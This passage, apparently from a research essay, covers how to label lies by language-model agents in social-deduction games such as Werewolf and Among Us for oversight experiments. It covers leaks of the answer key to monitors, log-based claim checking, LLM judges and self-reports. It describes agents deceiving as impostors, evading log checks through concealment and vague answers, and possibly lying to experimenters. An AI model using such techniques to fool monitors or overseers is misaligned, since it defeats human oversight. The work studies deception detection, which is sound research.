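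The village also won more often with the summaries, in 39.0% of games against 20.5% without them. But its win rate rose more when only the werewolves received the summary (to 31.3%) than when only the village's side did (to 25.3%). That is hard to explain if the summary works by helping its readers identify werewolves. The study leaves the cause open and proposes a control that keeps the prompt's format but shuffles its contents. The same control would suit an oversight experiment that gives some overseers extra information, since a new block of text may change behaviour whatever it contains.

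An experimenter who wants to know how well an uninformed overseer could do should leave players with private knowledge out of the average. Across all the agents that received summaries, the top suspect was a real werewolf 68.6% of the time, but that figure is inflated because werewolves know their teammates. When only the village's side had summaries, the rate was 49.3%, not so far above the 37.5% that a player would get by picking at random among eight others.

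Before relying on the framework, the researchers ran 1,138 automated tests, some of which checked that agents received only their own contexts and that the role summaries never drew on the true roles during play. They also report that no leaked role or private reasoning got past the filter on agents' replies. If they counted leaks using the filter's own rules, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they would have missed any leak the rules don't recognise.

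The filter is also a problem for research on deception because it removes "role leakage" from what agents say, which could include a werewolf carelessly giving itself away in public. In an oversight experiment, the overseer should have the chance to catch such a slip, because it is fair evidence. I would keep any slip that the other players could hear and remove only the leaks they could not hear.

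### How the answer key leaks to an overseer

A cue is a leak if someone in the overseer's position in a real game could not have had it, as with a folder named "werewolf_wins". A shaky alibi or a death that everyone at the table saw is fair evidence.

| Route | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Role-specific prompts or formatting | Werewolves' messages carry an extra heading | Swap two players' roles in the stored game, regenerate the overseer's input and look for any difference |
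| Later events | A death reveals a role after the statement under judgement | Compare the overseer's scores with the transcript cut at the statement and with the full transcript |
| File names, player numbers and order | The werewolves are always players 1 and 2 | Train a classifier on the metadata alone |
| Private reasoning | A scratchpad stays attached to the public message | Put a random string in every private field and search the overseer's input for it |
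| Side effects of the rules | A public counter resets after a secret move | Change only the secret move and compare the public displays |
| Published transcripts | A monitor saw the labelled games in training | Repeat the test on newly generated games |

Prompts are probably the easiest leak to overlook, because data that suits one kind of detector can ruin a test of another. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' Among Us data, the system prompt gives the player's role and, for an impostor, the names of fellow impostors. This does no harm when a probe reads the model's activations, since the model has to be given its role anyway. But a monitor that reads the same data as text could identify the impostor from the prompt alone. Each row also contains the player's whole response, with the public statement at the end, so the experimenter would have to extract that statement before showing it to an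 overseer.

The role-swap test changes the secret roles in a game but keeps the public speeches, votes and deaths the same. If the software builds the overseer's input only from public events, that input will be identical, character for character, before and after the swap. The players' actions don't have to make sense for their new roles, because the test only checks the software.

The rules can also reveal hidden information in less obvious ways. Regent Chess declares a draw after fifty half-moves (moves by either side) without a capture or a secret switch. If fifty pass without a capture and the game continues, both players can infer that somebody has switched. That inference is legitimate, but displaying the counter would also reveal when the switch happened. The designer avoided a similar problem with check. The software announces an attack on the king whether or not the king is still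 royal, so the announcement reveals nothing about the royal piece. A player whose king is no longer royal may respond to the threat as if it mattered, which would be misleading even though the player said nothing.

For the metadata test, the experimenter trains a simple classifier on everything in the game records except the words and moves: file names, player numbers, row order, message lengths and response times. The classifier then picks one player as a werewolf in each game held out of training. The experimenter holds out whole games because the classifier could otherwise recognise a game it had already seen. With two werewolves among seven players, random guessing would be right in about 57 of 200 test games, and usually in between 45 and 70. A score of 90 would point to a leak, unless the players could see the same cue. Players in a text chat can see message lengths, but they may not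 see response times, which a werewolf's longer prompt can increase.

A score near 57 is reassuring but not conclusive, since a stronger classifier might find a pattern that a simple one missed. The role-swap test is therefore also worth running, because its result doesn't depend on how good a classifier is.

### Whether players should know about the log

Privileged access may change the behaviour the experimenter wants to study. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, tested this with people. Each participant drew a number at random from a known distribution and then reported any number they liked, and their pay depended only on the report. The experimenter could check the drawn number in the observed condition but not in the unobserved one.

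The most common lie was to report the highest number, but some participants lied by less than they could have. These partial lies were more common when the experimenter could not see the draw, and also when the highest number was less likely to come up. Both findings fit the idea that some people want to look honest while they lie. A moderately high report looks more believable than the maximum, but that is little help to a liar if the experimenter can check the draw.

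In the unobserved condition, the experimenter cannot label any single report as true or false. Suppose 100 people each draw a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and 35 report a 10 while 18 report a 9. Honest reporting would produce about ten of each. Many people must have lied, and some of them probably reported a 9 instead of a 10, but the experimenter cannot tell who lied. Labeling each statement requires observing the hidden facts, but participants may then tell fewer of the cautious, plausible lies that would be hardest for an overseer to catch.

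This result may not fully carry over to games. The rules of Werewolf require werewolves to deceive, so a player has less reason to feel ashamed in front of the experimenter. The result is also about people, and a language model may respond to a notice about recording quite differently, or not at all.

Human participants should know that the software records their cards, roles and messages, because secret recording would be hard to defend. The experimenter can still reduce the pressure by keeping names out of the log and telling participants that nobody will read the hidden state until the game is over. With models, the experimenter can easily measure the effect directly by mentioning the log in the prompt for half the games and omitting it for the other half, with the same deals or roles in both. The experimenter can then compare how often players lie and how large the lies are.

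Players also need to know what the overseer can see. An impostor who suspects that the overseer has the role list has little reason to lie, and the experiment would record the absence of lies as honesty. The notice should be identical for every player, since one given only to impostors would be another role-specific prompt.

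## Labelling statements by the speaker's role and by the game log

The easiest way to label statements is by the speaker's role. A role label marks everything an impostor says as deceptive and everything anyone else says as honest. The experimenter needs only the role list, which the game already stores, and doesn't have to read the conversation.

### Labels copied from roles

de Ruiter and Kachergis (2018), in *The Mafiascum Dataset*, applied this rule to an internet forum where people play Mafia over several weeks. They joined all of a player's posts in one game into a single document and labelled it by whether the player was Mafia, which gave them 9,676 documents from 685 games. Because the forum assigns roles at random, the two groups of documents should not differ in the kind of person who wrote them. That is a real advantage over, say, film reviews, where people who write angry reviews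 may write differently anyway.

Given one document by a Mafia player and one by a villager, De Ruiter and Kachergis's classifier rated the Mafia player's as more suspicious about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But it isn't clear that the classifier was picking up lies. Mafia players wrote longer messages and posted less often. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest these players may have been waiting to hear a genuine opinion first, or may have disliked playing the role. A detector trained on role labels can do better than chance by learning how Mafia players behave, even if it cannot tell a false statement from a true one.

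Impostors also tell the truth much of the time. In *QUACK*, the game similar to Among Us, 62.6% of the impostor's checkable claims matched the log. The impostor's prompt includes advice to mix real information with strategic omissions. Labelling statements by role marks all those true claims as deceptive.

Some researchers accept labelling by role. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduced the test environment that supplied Hollinsworth and colleagues' Among Us data. A blog post on the project, also called *Among Us*, argues that impostors always deceive even when they aren't lying, perhaps because they want to gain trust and exploit it later. It reports that a language model's deception scores were almost identical to the split between impostors and crewmates, and concludes that the role can serve as the ground truth for deception.

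Labelling statements by the speaker's role is defensible if "deception" means hiding one's side, and role labels are the right ones for testing whether a monitor can find the impostor. They are poor labels for a lie detector. If a crewmate and an impostor both truthfully say "I was in Medbay", the crewmate's statement is labelled honest and the impostor's deceptive.

Loyal players lie too. In Avalon, Merlin has to stay hidden from the evil players, or spies, and often fails. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) recorded 20 games for *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*. The evil side won 13 of them, nine by naming Merlin. Merlin may therefore claim to be Percival, a loyal player who sees Merlin and an evil player called Morgana but does not know which is which. Percival's partial knowledge could explain some of what Merlin accidentally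 reveals.

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, checked for such lies by hand. They put a game in the "Lie" group if at least one loyal player made an explicitly false claim about a hidden role, and in the "Truth" group otherwise. Two of 21 Avalon games and two of 44 Mafia games were in the Lie group. The Avalon lies came mainly from Merlins posing as Percival. In the Mafia games, a few ordinary villagers claimed to be Mafia for fun, though they had no special role to hide.

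The split puts only four of 65 games in the group where loyal players lied, but it counts only false claims about roles as lies. A game stays in the Truth group even if Merlin lies by saying "I have no idea who the evil players are". The split also labels whole games, so it cannot show how many statements were lies. Xu and colleagues consider four games too few for firm statistics about how lying affects their method for inferring roles.

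Labelling individual statements doesn't remove this error if the labeller considers only impostors' statements. Stepputtis and colleagues labelled an untruthful statement as a lie of commission, omission or influence only when an evil player made it, so Merlin's false claim to be Percival gets no deception label in their data. *Lies We Can See* uses a language model to find individual deceptive acts in a game's log, but has it tag only impostors. Both sets of labels would count a detector's correct flag on a loyal player's lie as a false positive.

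Pooling data sets can hide these differences. *UNIDECOR* (2023) combines the Mafia documents with other deception data sets, including one of Diplomacy messages. The label "deceptive" describes the author's role for a whole game in the Mafia data but a single message in the Diplomacy data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues record the speaker's side and, separately, whether the statement is a lie, which gives four groups of statements. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers produced all 1,616 crewmate lies by replaying situations and instructing the model to assert a specific falsehood. Of the 1,616 truthful statements by impostors, 313 came from unaltered games, and the researchers produced the rest by a similar method. If the four groups are equal in size, the role label agrees with the statement label only half the time, so a detector that only spots impostors will do no better than guessing.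 The drawback is that a model may lie differently when instructed to.

### How QUACK checks a claim

*QUACK* labels claims by checking them against the log. In each game, five crew members ("Geese") and one impostor (the "Duck") move between ten rooms, and the software records every player's position at every tick, the game's unit of time. The researchers ran 270 games with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, split into nine match-ups of 30 games each. In three match-ups the same model played every seat, and in the other six one model played the crew and another played the impostor.

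Their Statement Verification Pipeline starts with a language model, GPT-5.5, which reads what a player said at a meeting and breaks it into separate claims. Each claim has one of five types:

- Location: a player was in a room, or moved through several rooms in a given order.
- Sighting: the speaker saw another player in a room.
- Activity: a player was doing a task, travelling or waiting.
- Accusation: the speaker suspects a player of being the impostor.
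- Defence: the speaker vouches for a player.

Ordinary code then checks the claim against the log. It first turns the claim's reference to time, such as "this round" or "when I found the body", into a window of ticks. It then rebuilds each player's path, including rooms the player only passed through, and tests the claim within that window. For a route, the code checks whether the player entered the rooms in the stated order. For a sighting, it checks whether the two players could see each other, and for an activity, it looks for the matching tasks and movements. The check is deterministic, so the same claim and log always produce the same verdict. The code also stores the evidence for each verdict so that a person can inspect it.

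Suppose Green spent ticks 1–3 in Storage and ticks 5–6 in Electrical, then did a task in Medbay during ticks 8–12. Yellow was never in Electrical. At a meeting on tick 12, Green might receive any of the five verdicts:

| Green's claim about this round | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I went from Storage to Electrical to Medbay." | true | the path matches |
| "I saw Yellow in Electrical." | false | Yellow was never there |
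| "I did my task in Electrical." | wrong room | Green did the task in Medbay |
| "I was in Storage the whole time." | near miss | Green was there only briefly |
| "I was about to start a task in Weapons." | unverifiable | an intention leaves no event in the log |

The time window matters as much as the path. After a meeting, the software moves the survivors to random rooms, so a claim that is true of one round may be false of the next. If Green says "I was in Storage earlier" and the code checks the claim against the wrong round, it will mark an honest statement as false.

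The code labels each accusation by whether the target was the impostor and what evidence the accuser had. Direct observations supported 45.0% of accusations. Another 43.4% followed testimony, meaning that someone else had already named the target at that meeting, and 11.5% had neither kind of support. The last group can include accusations based on other evidence. In one example, a crew member who had seen nobody called Bob the most suspicious "based on route and timing". The pipeline classes this as unsupported because nobody had yet named Bob, although other players' accounts of their routes can be good evidence.

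### How far to trust the verdicts

The researchers checked the pipeline by hand. A person reviewed 200 random claims and found that 199 had both been extracted faithfully by GPT-5.5 and received the right verdict. A person also listed all 223 claims in 20 random statements, and GPT-5.5 had found 220 of them.

These results are good, but they are less reassuring about false claims than about claims in general, because most claims are true and a random sample of 200 contains far fewer false claims than true ones. An experimenter who cares mainly about lies should check a separate sample of claims that the code marked false.

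A further test raises more doubt. The researchers repeated the claim extraction on the 30 games in which GPT-5.5 played every seat, using Claude Opus 4.7 instead, and kept the conversations, logs and checking code the same.

| | GPT-5.5 extracts | Claude Opus 4.7 extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per game | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| Crew's location and sighting claims marked false or wrong room | 12.4% | 21.4% |
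| Impostor's checkable claims marked false | 20.5% | 30.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 found 19% more claims than GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 had been found to miss hardly any. The two models may divide sentences differently, with one treating a route as a single claim and the other as several. The false-claim rates also rose by roughly half or more. Even with an exact log, the rates are inexact because they depend on which claims a language model extracts. It would be sensible to run two extractors and have a person examine the claims on which they disagree.

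### Who makes the false claims

With GPT-5.5 as the extractor, the code marked 15.1% of the crew's checkable location and sighting claims as false across all 270 games, compared with 22.1% of the impostor's. However, there are five crew members for each impostor.

Suppose that every player makes ten checkable claims:

| | Five crew members | One impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 50 | 10 |
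| Share false | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Expected false claims | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Share of all false claims | 77% | 23% |

Treating every false claim as a lie would attribute more than three quarters of the lies to the crew, who have no hidden role to protect. A detector trained on those labels would mostly learn to recognize mistakes. Labelling the same sixty claims by role also works badly. It marks all ten of the impostor's claims as deceptive, although only about two are false, and it marks the crew's seven or eight false claims as honest.

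Ten claims per player is a reasonable round number, since the 60.4 claims per game in the table above average about ten for each of the six players. That total includes accusations and claims that cannot be checked against the log. Players also do not all speak equally, because the dead cannot speak at meetings and an impostor under suspicion may talk more. If only four crew members are alive to speak, the impostor's share of false claims rises from 23% to 27%. The impostor would have to make more than three times as many checkable claims as each crew member to account for half the false claims.

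The two rates also measure slightly different things. The crew's rate covers only location and sighting claims and includes wrong-room verdicts, while the impostor's covers every type of checkable claim but counts only outright false verdicts. A fairer comparison uses the share of all checkable claims that the code did not mark true, which was 23.2% for the crew and 37.4% for the impostor. That gives 11.6 such claims from the crew and 3.7 from the impostor, so the impostor made 24% of them.

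Even these figures need some caution. When Claude Opus 4.7 played every seat, the published averages show that 38.8% of the impostor's checkable claims were true, 11.2% were false and none were near misses, which leaves half unaccounted for. Either that half were all wrong-room claims, which seems unlikely, or the averages include games in which the impostor made no checkable claims and so scored zero on both measures. If they include such games, counting everything "not true" as an error would overstate the errors. The researchers released their logs, so readers can recalculate the exact rates.

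The main result doesn't depend much on the choice of model or extractor. With the original rates and ten claims per player, the impostor's share of false claims is between 18% and 26% in all nine match-ups. In the games with two extractors, the share is 25% using the claims GPT-5.5 extracted and 22% using Claude Opus 4.7's, even though the underlying rates are very different. The number of impostors matters far more. With two impostors among six players and the same rates, the impostors would account for 42% of false claims.

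### Claims the log cannot settle

The pipeline drops some statements before it calculates these rates. The extraction prompt tells the model to leave out vague or unverifiable claims. If the model still extracts one and no logged event can show whether it is true, the code marks it unverifiable and excludes it from every rate. This is better than guessing, but it means the rates describe only the part of the conversation that was easiest to check.

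*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deceptive statements in Among Us into falsification (saying something false), concealment (withholding relevant facts) and equivocation (being vague or noncommittal). A check against the game log can directly catch only falsification, so impostors can evade it by using the other two. The paper also argues that training on human feedback discourages models from making overt falsehoods but often rewards them for hedging and leaving things out. If so, the log could become less useful as models improve, because more of their deception would be concealment and equivocation.

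Suppose an impostor makes ten checkable claims, three of them false. In the next game, it replaces the three false claims with remarks like "I was moving around a lot". The measured rate of false claims falls from 30% to zero, but the other players may be just as misled.

The same problem affects *QUACK*'s finding that impostors lie crudely. *QUACK* measures the sophistication of an impostor's deception as the share of near misses among its near misses and outright false claims combined, and the average was only 1.3%. But a near miss is an exaggerated claim about how long something lasted. The measure doesn't count misleading the others with a true alibi or by carefully saying nothing about one room. The result shows that when impostors made false claims, they seldom exaggerated in that way, but it is weak evidence that they cannot deceive more subtly.

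An experimenter can at least report coverage, the share of all assertions that received a true or false label. This requires an extractor that keeps vague claims and marks them as vague. Coverage should be reported separately for crew and impostors, because a large difference would suggest that one side is avoiding checkable claims. Claims that can't be settled should stay unlabelled. If an impostor makes ten checkable claims, two of them false, and ten that nobody can check, counting the uncheckable claims as honest would lower its measured rate of false claims from 20% to 10%.

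### From false to lie

*QUACK* uses the game log to determine whether a claim is false, but still uses the speaker's role to classify the false claims. It calls a crew member's false claim about a location or sighting "spatial hallucination", but counts an impostor's false claim as deception.

In games where GPT-5.5 played every seat, a crew member and an impostor each claimed to have seen a player alive who was already dead. The crew member claimed to have seen Diana in Security at ticks 2–3 and to have watched her leave at tick 4. The impostor claimed to have seen Eve in Security around tick 12. The log shows that both statements were false, but to find out whether either speaker was lying, the experimenter has to look at what that speaker knew.

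*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) labels statements by what the speaker knows in a version of Werewolf where cards can change hands. It labels a statement false only if the speaker knows with certainty that it contradicts the facts they currently have. The rule applies to both sides, so a villager who falsely claims to be the Seer is lying. If a player honestly says "I'm a Villager" without knowing that somebody has swapped their card, the statement is not labelled false, as it would be if labels were based on the final roles.

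In a game like *QUACK*, the experimenter can apply this idea by checking each claim against the full log and then against the text in the speaker's prompt. When the agents in *QUACK* speak, they draw on a running memory of the rooms they have been in, the players they have met, the movements they have seen, and the transcripts and outcomes of earlier meetings. During a meeting, they also see what others have said so far.

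| | Prompt supports the claim | Prompt contradicts it | Prompt leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log: true | honest | probable lie that happens to be true | guess or inference |
| Log: false | honest mistake | probable knowing falsehood | guess or invention |

The second check will clear some honest players of lying, especially those who repeat what they have heard. Suppose the impostor says that Yellow was in Electrical, and two crew members believe it and repeat it. The log contradicts all three, but only the impostor lied.

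When the prompt doesn't settle whether something happened, the label depends on whether the speaker guessed that it happened or claimed to have seen it. If Green's memory contains nothing about Yellow, "Yellow was probably in Electrical" is a guess. But if that memory lists everyone Green met, it contradicts "I saw Yellow in Electrical."

This also applies to the two sightings of dead players. In a game with one impostor, only that impostor can have killed Eve. If the kill was still in its prompt and it did not get the tick wrong, the impostor was probably lying. If the crew member's memory contains an earlier sighting of Diana, the crew member may have misdated it. If the memory contains no sighting of her, the crew member invented one.

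Even then, the invention could be an error. An agent's memory includes its own route, so nearly every false claim it makes about where it has been will contradict its prompt. If a contradiction were enough to prove a lie, many of the crew's errors would again be labelled as lies. Some evidence suggests that they are errors. In the 30 games with GPT-5.5 in every seat, the researchers removed the images and left only the text summary. The crew's rate of false location and sighting claims rose from 12.4% to 17.4%. Removing the images gave the crew no obvious new reason to lie, but it could easily have made them more confused about where they were.

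Hollinsworth and colleagues' data also suggest that many of *QUACK*'s false claims would no longer count as lies if the label took the speaker's knowledge into account. Their verdicts considered what each player knew, and they found crewmates' lies too rare to collect from ordinary games. Their players and method of judging differed from *QUACK*'s, so this does not show how many of *QUACK*'s false claims were honest.

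To separate lies from misreadings, the experimenter can ask the model the factual question again outside the game, as in the test described earlier. Only claims that contradict the prompt, whether false or true, need this test. If each player made ten checkable claims, a game would contain about ten false ones. Asking about each ten times would take about 100 model calls, roughly as many as the 107.5 that *QUACK* uses to play an average game.

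## Labelling statements with a judge or the speaker's own report

Code can check "I was in Medbay" against a log, but it cannot interpret "Funny how Yellow never mentions Electrical," which other players will hear as an accusation even though it claims very little outright. To label remarks like this, an experimenter can have a judge, either a person or a language model, decide whether the speaker believed the statement, or can ask the speaker. Both methods cover more of the conversation than a log check, but the labels can be wrong if the judge reasons poorly or the speaker isn't candid.

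### Remarks that code cannot check

Suppose Red, an impostor, killed Blue in Electrical, and Yellow truthfully reports seeing Red leave that room. Red might reply in any of these ways:

| Red's reply | What it conveys | Difficulty for code |
|---|---|---|
| "All my tasks are on the other side of the ship." | Red had no reason to be in Electrical | the literal claim is about tasks, not about where Red went |
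| "Why did Yellow run from the body?" | Yellow ran from the body | the claim sits inside a question |
| "Yellow is lying." | Yellow's report is false and Yellow knows it | the claim is about another player's statement |
| "Yellow is very quiet today." | Yellow is hiding something | no event in the log matches "quiet" |

Red knows that "Yellow is lying" is false, because Red remembers leaving Electrical. To catch the lie, a program would have to link Red's reply to Yellow's report and then check the report. The question about the body is harder to classify, but it presupposes something Red knows is false, so it seems reasonable to count it as an assertion. The remark about Yellow's quietness is an insinuation. If Yellow has said little, the remark is true, and a judge shouldn't call it a lie even if it misleads everyone.

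If the judge writes out the claims it finds in a statement before labelling any of them, a person reviewing a disputed label can see whether the judge misread the statement or was wrong about what the speaker knew.

### Judging by what the speaker knew

The rulebook in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* is a good model for a judge's instructions. The researchers used videos of people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game in which some players secretly look at or swap cards during a single night. They recorded the night actions by hand, since the starting and final roles alone don't always show who did what. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the transcripts, roles, votes and night actions to label 2,360 utterances.

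The rulebook has three labels, all based on the speaker's private knowledge at the time:

- TRUE means that the speaker knows the statement agrees with the facts they have.
- FALSE means that the speaker knows it contradicts those facts.
- NEUTRAL means that the speaker's information doesn't settle the matter. This label also covers questions, commands, opinions, hypotheticals and statements about what the speaker will do.

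In one example game, Hugo is the Seer, Iris has a Villager card, Jonas has a Werewolf card, and Kit is the Troublemaker, who may swap two other players' cards without looking at them. During the night, Hugo looks at Iris's card and sees "Villager". Kit then swaps Iris's card with Jonas's.

| Statement the next day | Compared with the final cards | Label under the rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo: "Iris is a Villager." | false | TRUE |
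| Iris: "I'm a Villager." | false | TRUE |
| Jonas: "I'm a Villager." | true | FALSE |
| Kit, guessing: "Iris is a Werewolf." | true | NEUTRAL |

The rulebook uses Hugo's statement as a test case. He reports what he saw, and the later swap doesn't make him a liar. The same reasoning applies to Iris. Jonas tries to lie but happens to be right, which counts as a failed lie under the rulebook. Kit's accusation is a lucky guess. A judge who compared these statements with the final cards would wrongly accuse Hugo and Iris of lying and clear Jonas, the only liar.

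The paper isn't entirely consistent on this point. Its description of the prompt for the models under test says that a player's final role determines whether their statements are true. An experimenter who copied that sentence into a judge's instructions would get the labels in the middle column.

The word "certainty", which the rulebook uses to define both TRUE and FALSE, also needs care. Everyone knows that cards may have moved, so neither Hugo nor Iris can be certain of Iris's role. Taken literally, the definitions would make many claims about roles NEUTRAL. The rulebook avoids this by treating what players last saw as what they know, and an experimenter should state that assumption explicitly.

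Gemini saw the complete record of each night and had to set aside whatever the speaker didn't know. That is risky, because a judge who has read the final roles may let them influence a label. It would be safer to give the judge only:

- the rules, including what each role can learn;
- everything the speaker had seen or heard, ideally as the exact prompt if the speaker is a model;
- the conversation up to the statement, including any question it answers;
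- the statement itself.

A program can compare the claim with the true state afterwards. The experimenter has a record of both, and the judge never needs to see the true state.

### Opinions as cover for lies

The rulebook labels a werewolf's accusation FALSE if the werewolf knows the target is innocent. But it labels opinions NEUTRAL, so a werewolf can avoid a FALSE label by adding "I think", for example by saying "I don't think Kaelan is a Werewolf" to protect a partner.

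Hollinsworth and colleagues are stricter. Their checking instructions count a killer's claim not to know who did it as a false statement about the killer's own mind. Their approach works better when the software assigns the roles, since the log shows that the werewolf had no doubt about Kaelan. The rulebook's approach suits a villager who says "I think it's Emil", because nobody else can check what the villager thinks. A single instruction can combine the two by having the judge count a stated opinion as a lie only if the speaker's private information settles the question and the opinion contradicts it.

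This choice could change many labels, because most talk in these games is not a plain factual claim. Of the 819 utterances from one of the two video collections, 84.5% are labelled NEUTRAL, leaving about 127 labelled TRUE or FALSE.

### How the FIBS data set labels game statements

The Among Us data of Hollinsworth and colleagues combine the speaker's side with a verdict on the statement, which gives the four groups described earlier, with 1,616 rows each. Four inexpensive language models checked every candidate row in the data set, including those from outside the games. Each model read the transcript under the same written rules and answered TRUTHFUL, UNTRUTHFUL, AMBIGUOUS or UNVERIFIABLE. The researchers kept a row only if all four answers matched its existing label. Under a later version of the rules, the judges must reconstruct a player's recorded movements before judging a claim about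 where that player was.

For Among Us and Werewolf, the researchers ran an extra check on statements labelled honest. They asked one of the four models whether the speaker had publicly misstated their own knowledge or motive, and dropped the row if the model found a falsehood. This gives the judge a second chance to notice false claims about motive. For example, a judge might pass a killer's statement "I just want to help the crew" as honest because it makes no claim about rooms or roles.

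This filtering removed a large share of the rows. The researchers estimate informally that it cut the proportion of wrong labels from about 6% to less than 2%. But it kept only statements on which four models agreed, so a detector may do well on them and still struggle with the hedged or ambiguous remarks that an overseer meets in a real game. An experimenter who uses such a filter should keep the disputed statements in a separate set and report how the detector scores them.

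The crewmates' lies have a similar drawback because they all came from instructed replays. A model told which falsehood to assert doesn't have to decide whether to lie, and it doesn't have to invent a story that fits what others have said. Its lies may be blunter, and its internal activations may differ from those of a model that lies to win. The detector could then learn to recognise the effects of the instruction.

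The truthful impostor statements allow a partial test of this, since only 313 of them came from unaltered games. If a detector scores those 313 clearly differently from the rest, it is probably reacting to how the researchers produced the statements, although differences in subject matter could also explain some of the gap. Reporting results separately for lies from unaltered games would also be useful.

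### What the 0.74% noise estimate covers

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in the whole data set are wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.57% to 0.99%. They used another language model, Claude Fable 5, as the reference, so the figure measures how often the labels disagree with that model and would miss any error the model shares with the labels.

Some of the agreement is built in. After a first round of checking, the researchers added thirteen refinements to the rules. Four dealt with confirmed label errors, and the other nine settled ambiguities the way Claude Fable 5 already had. That makes the labels more consistent but the reference model less independent. The four filtering judges also received the same version of each transcript as the reference model, so if a transcript left out something the player had seen, all five models could make the same mistake.

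The error rate in the games could also be much higher than the overall 0.74%. The Among Us groups contain 6,464 of the data set's 163,016 rows, or 4%. If a tenth of those rows were mislabelled, they would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, which would still be 0.74% if about 0.36% of the other rows were mislabelled. Anyone using the game data alone therefore needs a separate estimate of its error rate.

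### Asking the speaker

In *WOLF*, after each statement, the model that made it privately records whether the statement was deceptive, how confident it is in that answer, and what type of deception it used (omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication). Human players can label their own messages too, as some Diplomacy players have done.

The totals by role are surprising:

| Role | Statements | Self-marked deceptive | Share |
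|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 107 | 71% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 | 76% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 | 74% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 | 69% |

Villagers marked their own statements as deceptive almost as often as werewolves did, even though villagers have no secret role to protect. The gap of four or five percentage points could easily be chance, because there were so few statements. If these labels accurately identified lies, werewolves and villagers would have lied about equally often.

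More likely, the models understood "deceptive" very broadly. *WOLF* notes that villagers in particular admitted to hedging and cautious omissions. Almost any short statement leaves something out, so a model that sees "omission" on a list of deception types can find a reason to choose it. The breakdown by type supports this reading, since speakers chose omission 129 times and fabrication (saying something entirely false) only 28 times.

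These numbers are uncertain because the published figures conflict. The table by role adds up to 324 statements, which the paper also gives as its total. That would fit ten games, but the paper reports 100 games averaging 32.4 statements each, which would make 3,240. The abstract gives 7,320 statements and says that werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, far below the 76% in the table. The breakdown by type covers 710 statements and counts 60% of them as not deceptive. The high rate among villagers is still a reason to distrust broad self-reports, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often villagers deceive.

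Using speakers' own reports as ground truth also distorts the measurement of how well other players detect deception. *WOLF* reports that when other players flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had marked it that way about 72% of the time. But speakers marked roughly 70% of all statements as deceptive, so players who flagged statements at random would have matched the speakers' labels about as often.

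Self-reports still provide evidence about intent, which a game log cannot. If a werewolf says nothing about a room and privately records that it left the room out to protect itself, the experimenter learns why it stayed silent. The experimenter could make such reports more useful by asking a narrower question: "Did you assert anything that you believed was false? If so, quote it." It is best to ask this in a copy of the conversation that the player never returns to, because a model that has just described its own statement as deceptive may play differently on its next turn.

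The experimenter can then test the reports on claims that can be checked against the speaker's prompt. If a model admits to only half of its clear lies about where it has been, there is little reason to trust it when it reports no lie about a claim that nobody can check. A deceptive model may also lie to the experimenter, so a denial is weaker evidence than a confession. But the villagers' answers show that a model may confess to lying when it only left something out.

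### Labelling acts without words

Actions need their own labels. For *Lies We Can See*, two of the researchers independently went through 48 game logs and noted the impostors' deceptive acts. They then compared notes and produced a codebook, a fixed list of categories with definitions. It has 23 acts, 11 of them non-verbal.

The non-verbal acts fall into three groups. The first is camouflage, such as pretending to do a task. The second is pursuing and killing a victim, which includes stalking, waiting until nobody is watching and fleeing afterwards. The third involves bodies and meetings, such as walking away from a body without reporting it or reporting one's own kill. The verbal acts range from made-up alibis to vague or restrained speech.

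A log can show that an impostor walked past a body, but not whether the impostor ignored it on purpose, so the software prompts impostors to write a private one-line note on the purpose of each movement, task or kill. A language model judge uses these notes as evidence. The notes have the same weakness as other self-reports, although a note written alongside the action is probably more informative than a later explanation.

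The judge tags only impostors, so its tags can't show whether impostors move differently from crewmates. It found "blend-in wandering" 965 times in 192 games, but crewmates wander too, and nobody counted how often. The tag may therefore record ordinary movement that looks suspicious only because the judge knows who the impostor is. The researchers also caution that some of the labelled acts may simply be competent play.

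An experimenter could test this by removing the roles and private notes and having the judge label everyone's movements. If it tagged crewmates as often as impostors, movement alone would not be evidence of deception. To label intentions on both sides, the experimenter would need the same kind of note from every player. A crewmate's note might read "looking for the next task", which would rule out blend-in wandering.

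The two researchers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.792, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper reports a figure of 0.709 for agreement between people and the model, but calls it kappa in one place and Spearman's rank correlation in another. Either way, this is lower than the figure for the two researchers.

### Auditing the judge

*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* had people review a 20% sample of one of its two video collections and correct the labels they thought were wrong. The original and corrected labels agreed 96.6% of the time. That figure could overstate the judge's accuracy, because the reviewers apparently started from the existing labels, and a person who sees a plausible label may accept it without working through the evidence.

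Most labels were also NEUTRAL, so overall agreement can be high even when many TRUE and FALSE labels are wrong. In a set of 1,000 statements with 845 labelled NEUTRAL, an agreement rate of 96.6% allows 34 corrections. If all 34 fell on the 155 TRUE and FALSE labels, more than a fifth of those labels would be wrong. Even a few corrections can affect the results. Correcting the sample's labels raised one model's accuracy on TRUE and FALSE statements from 48.9% to 53.5% but lowered its average score across the three labels (macro-F1) from 56.1 to 51.0.

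A better audit has two people label the same statements without seeing the judge's answers or each other's:

1. Fix the judge's instructions, then draw statements at random from each combination of side and label. This ensures that the sample includes enough of the rare groups, such as lies by villagers.
2. Give both people exactly what the judge received, in random order, and have them use the same labels. They should also mark the words that decided each case.
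3. Calculate how often the two people disagree, separately for each group. Do the same for each person and the judge.
4. Have a third person settle the disagreements and record the reason for each one. If the instructions were unclear, rewrite them, relabel the data and repeat the audit on new statements.
5. Check a smaller sample by hand against the full log. The people and the judge have read the same material, so this is the only step that can reveal an observation missing from it.

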